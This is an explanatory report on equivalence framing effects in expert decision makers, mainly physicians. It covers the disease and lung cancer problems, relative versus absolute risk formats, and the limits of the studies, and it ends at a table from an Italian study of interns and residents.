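# Equivalence framing effects on expert decision makers

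## What is an equivalence framing effect, and how is one measured?

An equivalence framing effect is a change in judgment or choice caused by replacing one true description of a situation with another that implies the same facts. For example, a description of an operation could say "of 100 people who have this operation, 90 survive" or "of 100 people who have this operation, 10 die." Anyone who knows one number can get the other by subtraction, yet people who read the first description tend to think better of the operation than people who read the second. The description used, here the survival rate or the mortality rate, is called the frame.

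Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made the effect famous in 1981, and hundreds of experiments have followed, most of them on students and members of the public. Fewer have tested professionals who make consequential judgments, such as physicians, accountants, intelligence officers and judges. These professionals often work from figures that someone else has put into words, so it matters whether their training makes them less susceptible to the wording.

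### Invariance

Economists and philosophers took the effect seriously because it violates a rule that hardly anyone had questioned. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) call this rule invariance: "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference."

Tversky and Kahneman grouped invariance with three other assumptions of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Cancellation requires a chooser to ignore any circumstance in which both options have the same outcome. Transitivity requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Dominance requires choosing an option that is better in one circumstance and at least as good in every other. Tversky and Kahneman ranked the four by how hard they are to give up. Many theorists had already dropped cancellation, after the economist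 Maurice Allais and the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg devised gambles in which people violate it, and some had dropped transitivity as well. The revised theories all kept invariance, usually without stating it. Invariance is built into any model that represents an option as a list of outcomes and their probabilities, even before any axioms are added, because the list leaves out the wording.

This is why failures of invariance were more damaging than the earlier anomalies. A theorist could relax cancellation and still offer the result as a theory of rational choice, but one who relaxed invariance would have to call it rational to prefer surgery when given the number of survivors and radiation when given the equivalent number of deaths. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that no single theory can both prescribe good choices and describe the choices people make.

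People could satisfy invariance in two ways. They could recode every problem into one standard form before thinking about it, for example by converting all mortality rates into survival rates. Or they could value outcomes in strict proportion to the numbers, so that 200 lives count for a third as much as 600. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people do neither without prompting.

Under their definition, two descriptions are equivalent if the decision maker, on reflection, would accept them as descriptions of the same problem. Someone who still sees a difference after thinking it over has not violated the principle, and much of the later argument about framing is about whether such people are right.

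### The disease problem

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the best-known demonstration. Students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia imagined that the United States was preparing for an outbreak expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes to fight it. One group read the outcomes described as lives saved (the gain frame), and another read them described as deaths (the loss frame).

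| Frame | Sure programme | Gamble | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain (152 people) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 28% |
| Loss (155 people) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 78% |

If 200 of the 600 people are saved, 400 die, so the sure programme is the same in both rows, and so is the gamble. The gamble also saves 200 people on average (a third of 600), so the averages give no reason to favour either programme. Either choice is defensible, but invariance rules out a preference that depends on the row. Tversky and Kahneman add that they had seen the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

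The wording is flawed because "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, while the description of the gamble covers everyone. Earlier studies that described both parts of the sure option typically found that the effect disappeared, though most had fewer than 100 participants for that comparison. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, ran a much larger test with 1,697 US adults, who chose between a sure thing and a gamble in scenarios about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the usual incomplete wording, participants took the gamble in 23.8% of choices in the gain frame and 47.5% in the loss frame. With complete descriptions, the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%. An effect remained, but more than half of the usual gap seems to come from the omitted information.

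### Kinds of frame

The disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing, in which a sure outcome and a gamble are described in terms of either gains or losses. *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998) distinguished it from two other kinds of framing that researchers had been grouping with it. In attribute framing, the experimenter describes one feature of a single thing positively or negatively, such as by labeling ground beef 80% lean or 20% fat, and asks people to rate it, with no gamble involved. The operation that 90 of 100 people survive is also an example if people are asked only how good the operation is.

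Goal framing concerns persuasion. Both versions of a message recommend the same act, but one describes the benefit of doing it and the other describes the disadvantage of not doing it. For example, a message might tell women that breast self-examination raises the chance of finding a treatable tumour, or that skipping it lowers the chance. *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports that meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, find very small and mostly non-significant effects of goal framing. We can therefore infer little about the other two kinds of framing from evidence about goal framing.

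All three differ from what political scientists often mean by framing. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, contrasts equivalence framing (95% employment or 5% unemployment) with emphasis framing, in which the two messages raise different considerations. For example, a newspaper can present a Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of free speech or of public safety. Readers who change their minds between the two versions have read different arguments, so they haven't violated invariance. The two literatures are easy to confuse. Kühberger cites a count of 380 framing papers from 1997 to 2007, of which about 60% were on emphasis framing and only about 20% on equivalence framing.

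Some cases are hard to classify. In the mid-1970s, 44 to 48% of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, but only about 22% would "forbid" it. Druckman would count this as an equivalence effect provided that "not allow" and "forbid" mean the same thing, which is more a question about English than about rationality.

### Three ways to state the size

For example, DeKay reports that with the standard wording, participants took the gamble in 59 of 248 choices (23.8%) in the gain frame and 106 of 223 (47.5%) in the loss frame. The simplest measure of the framing effect is the difference between these percentages, 23.7 percentage points.

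Many papers report an odds ratio instead. The odds of gambling were 59 to 189 (0.31) in the gain frame and 106 to 117 (0.91) in the loss frame. Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of about 2.9. A ratio of 1 would mean that the frame made no difference. The 1981 result had a gap of 50 percentage points and an odds ratio of about 9.

Meta-analyses mostly use Cohen's d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, because it puts ratings and choices on one scale. For choices, dividing the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by 1.81 gives a good approximation of d. This is about 0.59 for DeKay's result and about 1.2 for the original disease problem.

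None of these measures requires the majority to switch options between frames, and we count any shift in choices as a framing effect in this report. In DeKay's data, for example, most people preferred the sure option in both frames, but more chose the gamble in the loss frame. Some researchers reserve the term for a full reversal, in which most people avoid risk in the gain frame and most seek it in the loss frame, so the same results can be reported as a framing effect in one paper and as a failure to find one in another.

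### The typical size in the general population

The original result was unusually large. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis, the first comprehensive one, covered more than 200 effect sizes from about 30,000 people and found an average d of 0.31. That average combined near-copies of the disease problem with tasks that resemble it only loosely. For the near-copies alone, a 1999 analysis of more than 40 studies found that 63% of people chose the sure option in the gain frame and 41% in the loss frame, a gap of 22 points.

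Steiger and Kühberger (2018) reanalyzed the 1998 data to correct for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish mainly significant results. Such corrections usually shrink an effect, but this one raised it to 0.52, and a separate set of experiments from 2016 gave 0.56. I would not read too much into the increase, because the method (p-curve) uses only significant results, so tasks on which framing has little effect tend to drop out.

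Large replications are better evidence, because nobody selected them for their results. The Many Labs project, which repeated 13 well-known psychology experiments, gave the disease problem to 36 samples and found a d of 0.60. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, found a d of 0.69 among 88,181 people in 47 countries, although they recruited through social media and asked about an epidemic during a pandemic. DeKay and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerating Psychological Science With Metastudies*, varied almost every feature of the problem, including the subject, the stakes, the probabilities and the layout, and found an average gap of about 26 percentage points. It is reasonable to expect a d near 0.6, or a gap of roughly 25 percentage points, from a problem built like the original.

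The evidence is less settled for studies that don't follow that template. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Studies that showed each person one frame gave a d of 0.50, which fell to 0.22 after a correction for publication bias. For attribute framing, Kühberger describes a meta-analysis of 25 studies about food in which the frame had a large effect on attitudes (0.82) and almost none on what people intended to do (0.05), so a frame that changes people's ratings may not change their decisions.

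### Who changes, and by how much

Most of these experiments use a between-participants design, in which each person sees one frame and the researcher compares the groups. This keeps people from noticing the change in wording, but it cannot identify who would choose differently under the other frame. McDonald and colleagues criticise an earlier review for treating the gap between groups as the share of people affected by the frame. That share can be much larger than the gap. The 50-point gap in the 1981 figures would appear if exactly half the population switched to the gamble under the loss frame and nobody else switched. It would also appear if 72% switched to the gamble and 22% switched away from it, in which case the wording would change the choice of 94% of people.

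A within-participants design shows both frames to the same person, often some time apart, so researchers can directly count the people who answer inconsistently. However, someone who recognises the second problem may repeat their first answer to look consistent, and the result then reflects that wish as well as the effect of the frame.

Comparing experts with laypeople is also difficult because experts are harder to recruit. Suppose that 200 laypeople answer a disease-type problem, 100 in each frame, and that 30 take the gamble in the gain frame and 55 in the loss frame. The gap is 25 percentage points, and the probability of a gap at least that large by chance alone (the p-value) is below 0.001. If only 40 experts take part, 20 in each frame, and six gamble in the gain frame and ten in the loss frame, the gap is 20 points but the p-value is about 0.20.

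The expertise-by-frame interaction tests whether experts resist a frame better than laypeople, by comparing the gap between frames in the two groups. A significant gap among laypeople and a nonsignificant one among experts does not show that expertise protects. Here the experts moved nearly as far as the laypeople, and their result missed significance because there were only 40 of them. The two gaps differ by 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −28 to +38. The data are compatible with experts being immune to the frame, and also with experts moving twice as far as laypeople.

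The choice of scale can also affect whether experts look more or less susceptible than laypeople. If the loss frame raises the share who gamble from 50% to 70% among laypeople and from 5% to 15% among experts, the effect on experts is smaller in percentage points (10 against 20) but larger as an odds ratio (3.4 against 2.3). Experts often start from a different baseline, so a study that reports only one scale may give an incomplete comparison.

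Interactions also take far more people to detect than the framing effect itself. With 88,181 participants, Rachev and colleagues were able to show that people who worried more about the coronavirus were slightly more susceptible to the frame. The interaction was 0.05 on a scale where the framing effect was 1.24. In the invented example, about 60 people per frame would give an 80% chance of detecting the laypeople's 25-point gap. To have the same chance of detecting that expertise halves the gap, a study would need more than 900 experts and as many laypeople.

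## Do physicians choose differently when told survival rates instead of mortality rates?

Physicians did choose differently in the best-known test, a choice between two treatments for lung cancer. Studies that used other diseases or presented the same numbers differently have had mixed results, and nearly all used hypothetical cases.

### The lung cancer problem

In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with various chronic conditions to imagine that they had lung cancer. Each person read how patients fare under surgery and radiation therapy, then chose between the two.

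Surgery gives a better chance than radiation of being alive after five years, but some patients die during the operation or soon afterwards. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients with operable lung cancer and found them quite averse to any risk of immediate death. For several of these patients, radiation seemed the better choice despite its lower five-year survival, so neither choice is a mistake.

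Some respondents read the survival frame and others the mortality frame:

| Of 100 people | During or just after treatment | By one year | By five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, survival frame | 90 live | 68 are alive | 34 are alive |
| Surgery, mortality frame | 10 die | 32 have died | 66 have died |
| Radiation, survival frame | 100 live | 77 are alive | 22 are alive |
| Radiation, mortality frame | 0 die | 23 have died | 78 have died |

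The deaths are running totals, so the 32 who have died within a year of surgery include the 10 who died around the operation.

The two treatments are closer than the five-year figures suggest. If we join the figures in the table with straight lines, the average patient lives about 2.8 of the first five years after surgery and about 2.9 after radiation. The argument for surgery is that 12 more patients are alive after five years. When the options are this close, a small influence either way could change someone's choice.

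Tversky and Kahneman pool the three populations when they report the results for this wording. Of the 247 people who read the survival frame, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 who read the mortality frame. This gap of 26 percentage points corresponds to an odds ratio of about 3.6 and a d of about 0.7, which is close to what large replications of the disease problem find.

In the disease problem, people who read about deaths became more willing to gamble, but here they moved away from surgery, the option with the immediate risk. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to the operative deaths, because cutting the risk of dying from 10% to 0% seems a bigger improvement than raising the survival rate from 90% to 100%.

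Other accounts of the same experiment give a smaller effect. Woodhead (2006), in *Debiasing the Framing Effect in Younger and Older Adults' Medical Decision Making*, reports that 25% chose radiation in the survival frame and 42% in the mortality frame, a gap of 17 points. The two sets of figures probably cover different people. Tversky and Kahneman's 583 respondents are only about half of the 1,153 who took part, and Tversky and Kahneman print one of several wordings that McNeil and colleagues used. Woodhead's figures look like an average over all the versions. If so, the frame had a larger than average effect in the famous version.

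Some versions named the treatments and others didn't. Respondents chose using life expectancies as well as cumulative probabilities, which are the shares of patients alive or dead by each date. In all three populations, surgery was more attractive when McNeil and colleagues named it, when they gave life expectancies instead of cumulative probabilities, and when they gave the chances of living instead of dying.

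Only the switch between survival and mortality rates is an equivalence framing effect. A physician can infer things from the word "surgery" that the numbers leave out, such as what the recovery is like. Life expectancy is an average over the whole course of the disease, so nobody could work out from it that one patient in ten dies around the time of the operation. People who changed their minds in response to the treatment names or the life expectancies had received different information.

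### What the physicians did

Tversky and Kahneman state that the framing effect "was not smaller for experienced physicians" or for business students with statistical training than for the clinic patients. They don't give separate percentages for each group.

The usually quoted figures are that 84% of the physicians chose surgery in the survival frame and 50% in the mortality frame. Many readers know these figures from Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* or from summaries of it. The problem gave results for the first month, one year and five years, but some summaries of the book mention only the first-month rate (90% survival or 10% mortality), which makes it seem that the physicians based their choice on a single number.

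The quoted percentages fit the pooled results. Physicians were 37% of the whole sample. If they were also 37% of each group in the pooled figures, and 84% and 50% of them chose surgery, then about 81% and 60% of the students and patients must have done so. The frame would then have shifted physicians by 34 points and everyone else by about 21. This is compatible with Tversky and Kahneman's remark, but it only checks whether the percentages are plausible and can't replace the original counts. It is also weak evidence that physicians are more susceptible than other people.

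McNeil and colleagues asked the physicians to choose as if they had the cancer themselves, although later summaries, including Woodhead's, sometimes describe the choice as one made for a hypothetical patient. Physicians who imagine being ill have to decide how much an early death would matter to them personally, and medical training teaches little about that. When recommending a treatment to someone else, a physician usually knows the patient's age and general health, can consult guidelines and colleagues, and may have to defend the advice. The 1982 experiment therefore shows that wording affected what physicians said they would want, but not whether it affected how they treated patients.

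### Misreading the death figures

A shift in choices violates invariance only if people understand that both descriptions state the same facts. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, argue that many readers of the lung cancer problem don't. Some read the running totals of deaths for surgery (10, 32 and 66) as separate groups and add them up, which gives 108 deaths per 100 patients, compared with 101 for radiation. These readers will think radiation is safer in the long run as well as at the start, when surgery actually has fewer deaths by year five (66 against 78). Readers are unlikely to make the same mistake with the survival figures, because the 68 people alive at one year are obviously among the 90 who survived the operation.

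Macchi and Zulato first repeated the original problem with 150 students in Milan, 50 each from medicine, statistics and other subjects. In the survival frame, 81.3% chose surgery, compared with 20.0% in the mortality frame, a far bigger gap than in 1982. The frame significantly affected choices in all three groups. On a scale where 1 is a perfect association, the association between frame and choice was 0.52 for medical students, 0.60 for students of other subjects and 0.74 for statistics students, but with groups this small the differences could easily be due to chance. Several participants complained that the numbers were wrong. One added them up aloud, got 108, and still chose radiation.

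In a second experiment, half of the 180 students read a version that listed the additional deaths in each period (10 during surgery, 22 more by one year and 34 more by five years). Framing made almost no difference in this group, where 73.3% chose surgery in the survival frame and 71.1% in the mortality frame. Among students who read the original running totals, 64.4% chose surgery in the survival frame and 22.2% in the mortality frame.

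A third experiment used only mortality figures and recruited 430 people online. When deaths were listed as running totals, 83.0% of participants chose radiation and 51.8% said the numbers were incorrect. When deaths were listed as additions, 68.5% chose surgery and only 11.4% said the numbers were incorrect. Of those who chose radiation after reading the running totals, 45.3% said it worked better in the long term, which is the opposite of what the figures show.

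This is good evidence that misreading produced much of the effect in Macchi and Zulato's samples, but it is less clear how much of the 1982 result it explains. In the original mortality frame, 56% of respondents still chose surgery, compared with about 20% in Milan, so fewer of the 1982 respondents seem to have added up the totals. Macchi and Zulato also tested no practising doctors, who have presumably read many survival tables.

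The new wording corrects the arithmetic but also makes surgery look better, which could have offset some of readers' fear of the operation. It gives 34 later deaths after surgery and 55 after radiation, a difference of 21, whereas the cumulative totals at five years differ by only 12.

Woodhead's results are also evidence that misreading is not the whole explanation. She gave younger and older adults the lung cancer problem in several formats, including one that listed the deaths in each interval separately, so that readers could not count the same deaths twice. Both age groups still showed a framing effect in that format. The safest interpretation is that running totals exaggerate the effect, by an amount that depends on the reader, but that some effect remains without them.

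### Other diseases and other decisions

All of these results come from a single problem. To find out whether it was typical, Christensen and colleagues tested twelve clinical cases in a 1995 study, *Pervasiveness of Framing Effects Among Physicians and Medical Students*. The medical students showed no framing effect. The residents (qualified doctors still in specialist training) and the experienced internists showed one in only two of the twelve cases, the same two for both groups.

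The study may have missed framing effects in the ten of twelve cases where it found no significant difference, because its ability to detect a modest effect in any one case depends on how many people saw each frame. Suppose the frame shifted choices by 10 percentage points in all twelve cases. With 50 physicians per frame, a test of any one case would detect the shift only about 17% of the time, so on average about two cases would reach significance and the other ten would not. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point shift in one case, a study would need nearly 400 people per frame. Testing students, residents and internists separately would take about 2,300 people, and it is hard to find that many clinicians who will work through twelve cases.

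The frame had a statistically significant effect in the same two of the twelve cases in both groups. If all twelve effects had been zero or equally small, two groups tested separately would have matched on both cases only about once in 66 tries. So the frame probably had a larger effect in those two cases than in the others. If so, how much framing shifts physicians' choices depends a good deal on the case, and a study that uses only one case, as most do, provides little evidence about physicians in general.

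The lung cancer problem suggests that framing may sway physicians when the options are closely balanced. A physician who already knows how to treat a condition has little reason to rely on the wording, but one who sees good arguments on both sides may decide based on whichever number stands out. This would also explain why the students differed from the doctors, if the two groups found different cases difficult. But the effects are so hard to detect that the difference may be due to chance.

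In a more recent study, *Framing Effects on Physicians' Judgment and Decision Making*, Blumenthal-Barby, Bui and Krieger (2014) surveyed general internists in the United States about decisions for hypothetical patients. They used five cases, each with two versions. One case was about contralateral prophylactic mastectomy, the removal of a healthy breast to prevent a new cancer. When the figures described a rise in mortality, 63.7% of the physicians recommended the operation, compared with 45.8% when the figures described an equally large fall in survival.

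Here the mortality frame made surgery more popular, but in the lung cancer problem it made surgery less popular. The two results are consistent if people react to the deaths that the wording brings to their attention, because mastectomy can prevent those deaths, while the lung operation causes some of them. We couldn't predict both results from a rule such as "mortality figures make doctors cautious" unless we first decided which option counts as cautious.

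Two other cases in the survey compared equivalent descriptions. More physicians preferred raloxifene to tamoxifen for preventing cancer when the survey presented the drugs' risks and benefits as gains (41.7%) than as losses (26.6%). In a case about cervical screening, 79.3% of physicians who read the patient's cancer risk as a frequency recommended another test within one to two years, compared with 62.5% of those who read it as a percentage. The remaining two cases changed the patient's sex or added information about costs. Neither change made a significant difference, but both altered the facts, so these cases don't test invariance.

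Finding effects in all three relevant cases is a stronger result than finding them in two of twelve. However, Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues invited 5,000 physicians, and only 159 (about 3%) completed the survey. Those who answered may not be typical, although the low response rate would not create a difference between frames if the versions were assigned at random. The estimates are also imprecise. If the physicians were split about evenly between the two mastectomy versions, the 95% confidence interval for the 18-point gap runs from roughly 3 to 33 points.

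### Giving both figures

An obvious remedy is to give physicians both survival and mortality figures. Mazur and Hickam (1990), in *Treatment Preferences of Patients and Physicians*, tried this with the lung cancer data, without naming the disease or the treatments. Patients who saw both sets of figures at one month, one year and five years favoured the treatment with better short-term survival, as people do when they see only mortality figures. The death rates seem to have influenced them more than the survival rates did.

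Mazur and Hickam then presented data for six points in time instead of three. Both patients and physicians now preferred the treatment with better long-term survival, as people do in the survival frame. The underlying data were the same, so the added detail had changed the choice. One plausible reason is that people paid less attention to the operative deaths when they were one figure among six.

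This second shift isn't a clear violation of invariance, because six points contain more information than three. But it makes neutral presentation harder, since someone who reports both survival and mortality still has to decide how many dates to include and which ones. A treatment with early deaths will look worse in a table with many early dates than in one that runs to ten years.

Combined presentations may still reduce the framing effect. In *Human decision-making in medicine*, Roswarski gave 190 physicians and 145 psychology students a version of the lung cancer problem that combined cumulative probabilities with life expectancies. The students showed a significant framing effect and the physicians did not. The physicians also differed significantly from the students, and from both the students and the physicians in the original study. These direct comparisons are stronger evidence than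 a significant effect in one group but not the other, though a difference in overall choices would not show that the frame affected the groups differently.

With about 95 physicians per frame, Roswarski's study would very probably have detected a shift as large as the one in 1982, but would have missed a 10-point shift more often than not. The physicians may have used the life expectancies, which summarise the outcome in a single number and favour surgery, while the students continued to react to the deaths. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients* (2011) also reports, for the different task of judging how much a drug helps, that people answered most accurately when they saw several kinds of figure together.

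### Real patients and settled opinions

Hypothetical cases let experimenters change the wording while keeping everything else constant, but this may also exaggerate the importance of wording. A physician reading about an imaginary patient has only a paragraph to go on, whereas a physician in a clinic also considers scans, test results, memories of similar patients and the patient's wishes. None of the randomised framing studies of physicians published up to 1999 measured what physicians did in practice.

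In *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions in the real world*, Siminoff and Fetting (1989) studied 100 breast cancer patients and their physicians as they made actual decisions about adjuvant therapy, the additional treatment that follows surgery. They found no significant association between how the physician framed the outcomes and either the treatment chosen or whether patients accepted the physician's recommendation. They had expected patients to choose more aggressive, non-standard treatment when the physician described the outcomes negatively. They concluded that spoken explanations, along with other considerations that mattered more to the decision, weaken the framing effect in practice.

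That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. Siminoff and Fetting also found that physicians tended to frame outcomes in much the same way for every patient, however severe the disease. If nearly every patient hears the same frame, it could influence all of their decisions without showing up as a difference between them. The study also concerns how patients respond to their physicians' wording. Physicians reading a trial report or a colleague's summary might respond differently.

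The review *Describing treatment effects to patients* (2003) supports a similar conclusion with more data. Across the studies it covers, people were about 1.5 times as likely to prefer surgery when they read survival figures as when they read mortality figures. The effect was less convincing, though still present, in good-quality studies and in studies of actual decisions. This gives some reason to expect the effect to be smaller in the clinic than on a questionnaire, though not to expect it to disappear.

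Research on clinicians at work often uses the word "framing" in a looser sense. Awanzo and Thompson (2025), in *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, reviewed 16 articles on biases in emergency and intensive care and found three that reported framing effects. In one, researchers interviewed ten senior doctors about giving blood to injured patients before they reach hospital, and identified framing in five of the interviews. Another was a qualitative study of end-of-life decisions for elderly patients, and the third discussed how the presentation and order of information may affect decisions about extremely premature babies.

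Clinicians' accounts of these consequential decisions contain signs of framing, but none of the three studies compared clinicians who had received the same facts in different words. When a paramedic hands over a patient and remarks that it looks like a heart attack, the doctor receives an opinion as well as the facts, and may be right to give it some weight. In Druckman's terms, much of this framing is closer to emphasis framing than to equivalence framing.

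In Roswarski's dissertation, the effect of the wording also depended on who the patients were. When choosing between treatments, the same physicians showed the usual framing effect if the patients had haemophilia, but none if they were intravenous drug users. The difference appeared in the survival frame, where the share of physicians who chose the riskier treatment varied with the patient group.

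The physicians who ignored the frame seem to have done so because an attitude towards the patients had already influenced their choice. This fits with the idea that wording matters most to physicians who have no settled view of the case. It also means that a failure to find a framing effect is not always a sign of careful reasoning, because either prejudice or a well-founded treatment protocol can make a physician indifferent to the wording.

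## Do physicians judge a drug differently when its benefit is stated in relative terms?

Physicians usually rate a drug more highly when they read that it cuts deaths by a third than when they read that it cuts deaths from 6% to 4%. This difference tends to be larger than the one caused by switching between survival and mortality rates. Part of it may be reasonable, though, because physicians can't tell from a relative figure alone how common deaths were without the drug.

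### One result in five formats

Suppose that 6% of patients die while taking an old drug and 4% die while taking a new one. A trial report can state this result in at least five ways:

| Format | Statement | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 4% die on the new drug, 6% on the old | |
| Survival | 96% live on the new drug, 94% on the old | 100 − 4 and 100 − 6 |
| Absolute risk reduction | Mortality falls by 2 percentage points | 6 − 4 |
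| Relative risk reduction | Mortality falls by a third | 2 ÷ 6 |
| Number needed to treat | 50 patients must take the new drug for one to avoid death | 100 ÷ 2 |

The relative figure looks large because death is the rarer outcome. If we divide the same two percentage points by the survival rate instead, the new drug raises survival by only 2.1% (2 ÷ 94).

A reader can calculate the rest of the table from the two mortality rates, but can't recover those rates from "a third" alone. A fall from 60% to 40% is also a cut of one third, and so is a fall from 0.6% to 0.4%. Among 1,000 patients, the first fall would mean 200 fewer deaths and the second would mean two fewer. The absolute reduction is incomplete too, since a fall of two points could be from 6% to 4% or from 50% to 48%. But a prescriber can use it to work out how many deaths the drug prevents, which isn't possible with the relative reduction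 alone.

This makes the relative format a weaker case of equivalence than the survival and mortality rates that McNeil and colleagues compared, where either rate can be calculated from the other. A doctor who reads only that a new drug cuts deaths by a third has to guess the baseline risk of death without it. One who guesses 30% will expect the drug to save ten patients in every hundred, and has good reason to be more enthusiastic than a colleague who has read that it saves two. The two doctors have received different information, so their disagreement doesn't violate invariance. Stating the baseline restores the equivalence, because a doctor can then calculate that cutting a 6% risk by a third leaves 4%.

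### The Geneva trial

The best direct comparison of doctors and patients comes from a 2011 article on two postal surveys in Geneva. The researchers wrote to every practising doctor in the canton and to adults who had recently left hospital. They analysed answers from 1,431 doctors (a 56% response rate) and 1,121 patients (65%).

Everyone read about a hypothetical trial with the results in the table above. The new drug improved survival but caused more digestive side effects. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a format and asked how the new treatment compared with the old one. These percentages rated the new drug as better:

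| Format | Doctors | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Survival (96% against 94%) | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| Mortality (4% against 6%) | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| Relative reduction (a third) | 93.8% | 89.3% |
| All three | 69.8% | 71.2% |

Only the first two rows cleanly test invariance. Doctors were 16.5 percentage points more favourable when they read about deaths rather than survivors, and patients were 15.1 points more favourable. As in the mastectomy case, presenting outcomes as deaths made the treatment that prevents deaths more appealing. Doctors who read the relative figure were a further 25.5 points more favourable, but this increase is harder to interpret because they had no baseline.

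The strength of doctors' opinions varied even more. Over 60% of those who read the relative reduction called the new drug "clearly better," compared with fewer than 10% of those who read survival rates. Some doctors saw one of two further formats. About nine in ten favoured the new drug when they read that it lengthened survival by half, which assumes a constant death rate. The number needed to treat also made doctors more favourable than the three formats together did, but the difference was smaller.

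The researchers had expected doctors to be less affected than patients, since doctors read more trials and know more statistics. But the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly in any format, and the expertise-by-frame interaction was not significant either (p = 0.40). Ratings were higher in the relative format than in the survival format, by 42.0 points among doctors and 37.6 among patients. The sample was large enough to make a much smaller effect among doctors unlikely. If the formats divided each sample evenly, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from doctors moving about 5 points less than patients to doctors moving about 14 points more. The effect was also similar across specialties and age groups.

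In the two surveys, doctors read that the disease was HIV infection and that the result was statistically significant, while patients read only about a viral disease. More than a fifth of the patients who returned the questionnaire skipped the scenario, and those who skipped it were more often older or less educated. The remaining patients were probably better with numbers than patients in general, which could have hidden some advantage for doctors.

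The question was also ambiguous. If it meant only which drug worked better, "the new one" was the right answer in every format, and doctors shown the relative figure gave that answer most often. If it meant which drug was better overall, doctors had to weigh two lives per hundred against an unspecified amount of digestive trouble, and could reasonably have chosen either drug.

### What counts as the undistorted answer?

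None of the formats is false, so judging which one misleads requires a standard of comparison. The Geneva researchers used the group that saw all three formats, reasoning that people who have seen a result presented in several ways come closest to a considered opinion. By this standard, mortality rates distort least. Among doctors and patients combined, the odds of a favourable rating with mortality rates were 0.89 times those in the all-formats group, which is not a significant difference. The corresponding odds ratios were 0.45 for survival rates and 4.4 for the relative reduction.

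The yardstick has some appeal because Tversky and Kahneman also defined equivalence by what a decision maker would accept on reflection, but printing three sets of numbers doesn't make anyone reflect. The average of the three single-format percentages is 71.3% for doctors and 69.3% for patients, within two points of the all-formats results. We would see similar results if a third of readers reacted to each figure and ignored the other two. Mortality rates would then match the yardstick only because they happen to fall in the middle, and adding another relative figure would move the yardstick.

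The trial can't show that people judge a drug most accurately when they see several formats, because it assumed this in order to measure how much the other presentations distorted their judgment.

In *Communicating effectiveness of intervention for chronic diseases*, Stovring, Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues (2008) asked 1,169 Danes aged 40 to 59 whether they would accept a treatment to prevent heart disease, first after showing them its benefit in one format and again after showing them four formats and a picture. Of those who had started with the absolute reduction, 6% changed their decision, compared with 9% of those who had started with the relative reduction, but the difference was not significant. This within-participants design follows individuals, which the Geneva trial could not do, but it carries the usual risk that people repeat their first answer.

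*The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction on Decisions*, a randomised trial about cholesterol-lowering statins, uses another standard, namely whether people's decisions fit the importance they attach to a drug's good and bad effects. This seems the most defensible of the three. Someone who dreads side effects should turn down a drug that someone else should take, so no single acceptance rate is correct. It is also the hardest standard to apply to physicians, who would have to know their patient's values.

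### When doctors know the baseline

Many experiments on physicians share the weakness of the Geneva relative format. In Bobbio (1994), *Completeness of reporting trial results*, 148 general practitioners rated their willingness to prescribe several drugs, without knowing that all the results came from a single trial. Their average willingness was 77% when the result was stated as a relative reduction, 24% as an absolute reduction, 34% as the number needed to treat and 37% as the percentages of patients who avoided a cardiac event. A fifth description added that the drug had raised overall mortality. Although this was new information rather than a new frame, average willingness was 23%, almost the same as for the absolute reduction alone.

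Hagström, Gunnarsson and Rosenfeld (2013), in *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking*, report an even sharper contrast among Swedish general practitioners, who answered on keypads during lectures. When asked whether they would take medication to halve their own ten-year risk of cardiovascular death, 68% said yes. Shortly afterwards, only 18% said they would take it to raise their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%. The doctors always heard the relative version first, from a lecturer who was about to discuss the concept of risk. That version also left out the 2% baseline, so a doctor who assumed a baseline of 20% could consistently have accepted the first offer and declined the second.

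By 1999, researchers had run twelve randomised trials of how framing affects doctors' opinions or intentions. Seven compared relative risk reductions with absolute risk reductions or numbers needed to treat. In simple cases, doctors viewed a treatment most positively when its benefit was stated as a relative reduction. The trials had many methodological shortcomings. Factors that weakened the effect included a risk of harm from the treatment, doctors' existing opinions about it, and greater clinical experience.

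To find out whether the missing baseline explains the effect, Marcatto, Rolison and Ferrante (2013), in *Communicating clinical trial outcomes*, supplied it. They gave 95 interns and residents at an Italian hospital one of three descriptions of a new drug for high blood pressure. One stated that five-year mortality fell from 7.8% to 6.3%, another that it fell by 20.3%, and the third that it fell by 20.3% from 7.8%. The physicians rated the drug from −3 to 3:

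| Description | Effectiveness | Willingness to prescribe |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| Relative | 2.07 | 1.73 |
| Relative with baseline | 2.24 | 2.06 |

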